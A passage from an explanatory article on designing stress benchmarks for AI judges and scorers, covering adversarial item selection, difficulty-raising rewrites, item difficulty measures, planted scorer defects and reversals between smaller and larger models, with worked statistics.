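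These failures could still come from wrong labels. Other models did worse on sentences that had fooled more of the five models used for selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51 on sentences that had fooled two of the five, but −0.03 on those that had fooled four or five. The last group should contain the most widely shared blind spots, but mislabelled sentences would also collect there. Telling them apart requires a linguist, who could start with the 25 sentences that models judged correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts.

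The control scores are probably a little too high. Burkert and colleagues describe the control sentences as free of adversarial selection, but leaving out every sentence that fooled two or more models selects for easy ones. A random sample of everything the linguists wrote would have given lower scores. However, the linguists were trying to fool the models, so errors in everyday text may be even easier for the models than those in the control sentences.

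The team also measured how much circular selection had lowered scores. For each company with a model among the five, they kept only the sentences that would have qualified without that model's verdict, then checked whether the company's models gained more than everyone else's. Meta's models gained 0.11 more, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 more, while the differences for Google and OpenAI were negligible. The xAI model used for selection was not among the 53, so the company's other models had lost points through weaknesses they shared with it. Leaving the selecting models out of a ranking may therefore not remove the bias against related models.

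### Did the harder version keep its answer?

Testers can also make hard cases by rewriting easy ones, then use the originals as the control set. But rewriting can break a case by removing a fact the answer depends on or by allowing a second good answer.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans made by AI agents. Each of the 3,808 records has a request, a list of software tools and the correct sequence of calls to those tools. The team wrote easy, medium and hard versions of every request by making the wording more ambiguous without changing the correct sequence. The judges marked the plans on four criteria, such as whether the calls came in the right order. A program also marked the plans, and a judge's score is 100% minus the average difference between its marks and the program's.

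A separate check, with GPT-5.4 as a judge, tested whether the rewrites were harder. The judgments unanimously confirmed an increase in difficulty from medium to hard in 93.9% of records, but from easy to medium in only 58.1%. Many of the medium requests simply paraphrased the easy ones. Verma and colleagues therefore base their conclusions about difficulty mainly on the step from medium to hard.

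A harder request may no longer fit its answer key, because the key comes from the original, clearer task and an ambiguous request may allow several sensible plans. One annotator marked plans for 120 of the hard records and agreed with the program on 92.7% of the marks. Agreement was only 82.5% on the details supplied to each tool, because the program penalised extra details that the annotator considered harmless. Small disagreements like these can change a ranking. When the judges could see the correct sequence, QwQ-32B ranked first by the program's marks but fourth by the annotator's. With only one annotator, it is hard to tell which ranking is right.

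Some of the low scores came from the prompt, which told the judges to give full marks by default. When the judges could not see the correct sequence, all six averaged between 78% and 80% on hard requests. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling that larger models can't overcome, but it depends partly on that default. With half marks as the default, scores rose by at most one point on plans from the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans from the two weakest.

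*HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) automates the rewriting. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 11 variants of a question in each of four rounds, keeping the expected answer fixed. The target model answers each variant ten times, and the next round builds on the variant it answers worst. A variant is kept only if Opus agrees in at least two of three calls that the text still supports the expected answer, and in at least two of three other calls that it looks realistic. *HARDEN* tests models that answer questions, but the same checks would also suit a benchmark for scorers. In one case, adding formal recitals to a confidentiality agreement cut a large Qwen model's accuracy from 100% to 30%, although the clauses that settled the question had not changed. On 200 biomedical questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 37.9%.

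To test the correctness check, Kumaran and colleagues showed people 40 rewritten questions beside the originals, including 20 that the check had accepted and 20 that it had rejected. Most participants approved 39 of the 40, including 19 that the check had rejected. Because they approved almost everything, their approval of the accepted questions is weak evidence that the check worked. Without the rejected questions, the researchers could have reported that people endorsed all 20. Anyone who asks people to approve hard cases should include some that are known to be broken.

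In a second test, the researchers themselves labelled financial questions, including some that they or a model had broken on purpose. The check matched their labels on 18 of 21 questions, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 95%.

Even a fairly accurate check may not be enough, because the search selects whatever lowers the target model's accuracy. Suppose 10% of variants no longer support the expected answer and the check catches 85% of those. Then 1.5% of all variants are broken but accepted. With 44 variants per question, about half of the searches would include at least one, and the search would have a good chance of selecting it because the model would rarely give the expected answer. HARDEN discards variants that the model never gets right, which removes some of the broken ones. But Opus both writes and checks the variants, so it may miss its own mistakes more often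 than another model would.

### Easy for people, hard for judges

The best stress cases are hard for scorers but easy for people, because people can then supply labels that nobody disputes. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examines how often the cases that are hard for scorers are also hard for people. It uses SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. Seventeen language-model judges, each with at most 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries.

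The researchers fitted two models related to the item response model, one to the human ratings and one to the judges' ratings. Each model predicts a rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and how hard it is to score high on the criterion being rated. A summary is hard to judge on that criterion if the actual ratings are far from the predicted ones. For example, if the model predicts a 4 from each of three raters and they give 5, 4 and 1, the average distance is 1.33.

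Human raters and automatic judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.371, but hardly agreed about which were hard to judge (0.089). Weak judges and careless raters don't explain the low agreement on difficulty. With only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the correlation for difficulty was still only 0.092.

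By the study's cut-off, 74.7% of the summaries were hard for the judges on consistency with the article, compared with 50.8% for people. Coherence was harder for people, at 57.3% compared with 34.8% for the judges. Summaries made of sentences copied from the article were harder for judges than for people. A tester with a limited annotation budget should therefore look for factual consistency cases first, because hard cases about coherence are likely to have disputed labels.

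An item is "hard" here if its scores are difficult to predict, even if they are correct. Suppose a summary is well written but contains a false claim, and every rater gives it 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency. The raters agree completely, but the model predicts similar scores for both qualities, so the summary counts as hard on each. The measure can help find possible stress cases, but someone still has to check whether the judges scored them wrongly.

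### The spread of difficulty

If all of a benchmark's items are about equally hard, it can show that scorers fail at that level of difficulty, but not the level at which they begin to fail. Sun and colleagues use an item response model to place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), then describe how difficulty is distributed with two numbers.

The first number, mismatch, is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match a target distribution. Suppose a benchmark has five items at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the target is an even spread at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The items would have to move 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so the mismatch is 0.12. The second number is the widest stretch of the scale with no items, which here is 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9.

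The gap between two models on the benchmark differs from their gap on the target distribution by at most L times the mismatch, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the scale. If L is 0.5 in the example, the benchmark gap can be off by up to six percentage points, and the benchmark can't reverse the order of two models that are further apart than that. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to an empty stretch can go undetected however often the tester repeats the test.

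Of the 25 language-model benchmarks examined, ten had a mismatch of 0.10 or more with an even spread. Adding three new items to each benchmark, written to fill the widest gaps, shrank the three largest gaps by 21% to 39% in total.

An even spread of difficulty is only a default when nothing is known about the cases that matter. A stress benchmark may have good reason to concentrate its items near the point where scorers start to fail. Sun and colleagues also rescale difficulty separately for each benchmark, so an even spread doesn't prove that the hardest items are hard for current models.

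Using only the hardest items does not always help to separate systems, either. M-GATE also has a translation test of 100 sentences, and for its main results Burkert and colleagues kept the 50 on which four strong models had scored lowest. The range of the four models' average scores widened from 0.18 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale, which they describe as roughly 40% more discrimination. But halving the number of sentences also raises the sampling error by about 41% if the scores vary as much as before. The hard half therefore probably separates those four models no more reliably than the full set, though it is cheaper to run.

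### Planting a defect

The sentinel metrics at WMT exposed faults in a method of ranking metrics, and a tester can use the same idea to check a benchmark's cases. The tester damages a scorer that works well in a known way and sees whether its score on the benchmark drops. For example, replacing every digit with a zero before scoring keeps the scorer from detecting changed numbers, and adding points for every hundred words makes it overrate long texts. The share of planted defects that cause a clear drop estimates how sensitive the benchmark is.

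A drop in score is clear only if enough cases involve the defect. Suppose the intact scorer orders 90% of 200 pairs correctly, and the damaged one is identical except that it guesses whenever the correct order depends on a number. If 20 pairs depend on a number, the scorers will differ on about ten, and the intact scorer will be right on about nine of those. A split at least that uneven in either direction would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the benchmark has detected the defect. If only four pairs depend on a number, the scorers will differ on about two, too few to reveal the defect. Even with 20 such pairs, the overall score falls by only four points, so the tester should compare the scorers pair by pair.

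Gross defects are easy to detect. Almost any test would have exposed the three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences. Verma and colleagues introduced a subtler defect by giving two judges the correct sequence of calls for a different request. The judges' scores changed little on plans by Llama 3.3 70B for easy requests. QwQ-32B's score fell from 96.6% to 95.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 90.7% to 92.5%.

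QwQ-32B may have ignored the wrong sequence, since it scored 95.6% without being given one. The test may also be insensitive, because most of Llama's plans for easy requests seem to have been good, and a scorer that gave every plan full marks would probably have done well too. It would be useful to include such a scorer in the comparison. M-GATE avoids this problem by using MCC, which is 0 for a model that gives the same answer to every sentence.

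Planted defects cover only weaknesses that somebody has thought of, and a short list of them gives a rough estimate of the share a benchmark can expose. If a benchmark exposes eight defects out of ten, the true share for defects of that kind could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

### When the weaker model wins

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, rate benchmarks by a standard that suits ranking. A good benchmark, in their view, orders models as similar benchmarks do, spreads their scores widely and has few items on which a smaller model beats a larger one of the same family. They measured this on 15 benchmarks with 11 models from four families. For the last criterion, they counted the share of comparisons in which the larger model failed an item and the smaller one passed it, and turned it into a score called Capability Alignment Deviation:

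CAD = e^(−12 × share of reversals).

Higher scores are better despite the metric's name, and a score of 1 means no reversals. SIQA, a test of social common sense, scored 0.23, which corresponds to reversals in about 12% of comparisons. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, scored 0.85, which corresponds to reversals in a little over 1%.

Removing such items makes sense for ranking. A subset of 35% of the items, selected using the paper's measures, ranked the models in close to the original order (rank correlation 0.93). However, the number of reversals, where a smaller model gets an item right and a larger one gets it wrong, also depends on how hard the test is. If the larger model gets 70% of items right and the smaller one 50%, independently of each other, reversals occur on 15% of items. If they get 10% and 2% right, reversals occur on fewer than 2%, because the smaller model almost never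 succeeds. AIME may have scored well partly because the weakest model solved none of its problems.

In a stress benchmark, the tester may be looking for reversals. On JUDGEREVA's omissions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 93% of items and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 86%. Sonnet must therefore have failed at least 7% of the items while Haiku passed them, which caps the CAD for this pair at about 0.43. Qian and colleagues treat a CAD below 0.4 as a sign of significant quality problems. But removing the items that only Haiku passed would also remove the best evidence that Sonnet is weak on omissions.

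Some reversals come from wrong labels or lucky guesses, so a tester can't treat every reversal as a finding. The tester can find many of the wrong labels by reading the items, and most of the lucky guesses by running both models again. The tester can then write new items of the same kind. If the stronger model still does worse than the weaker one on those, it has a real failure mode.
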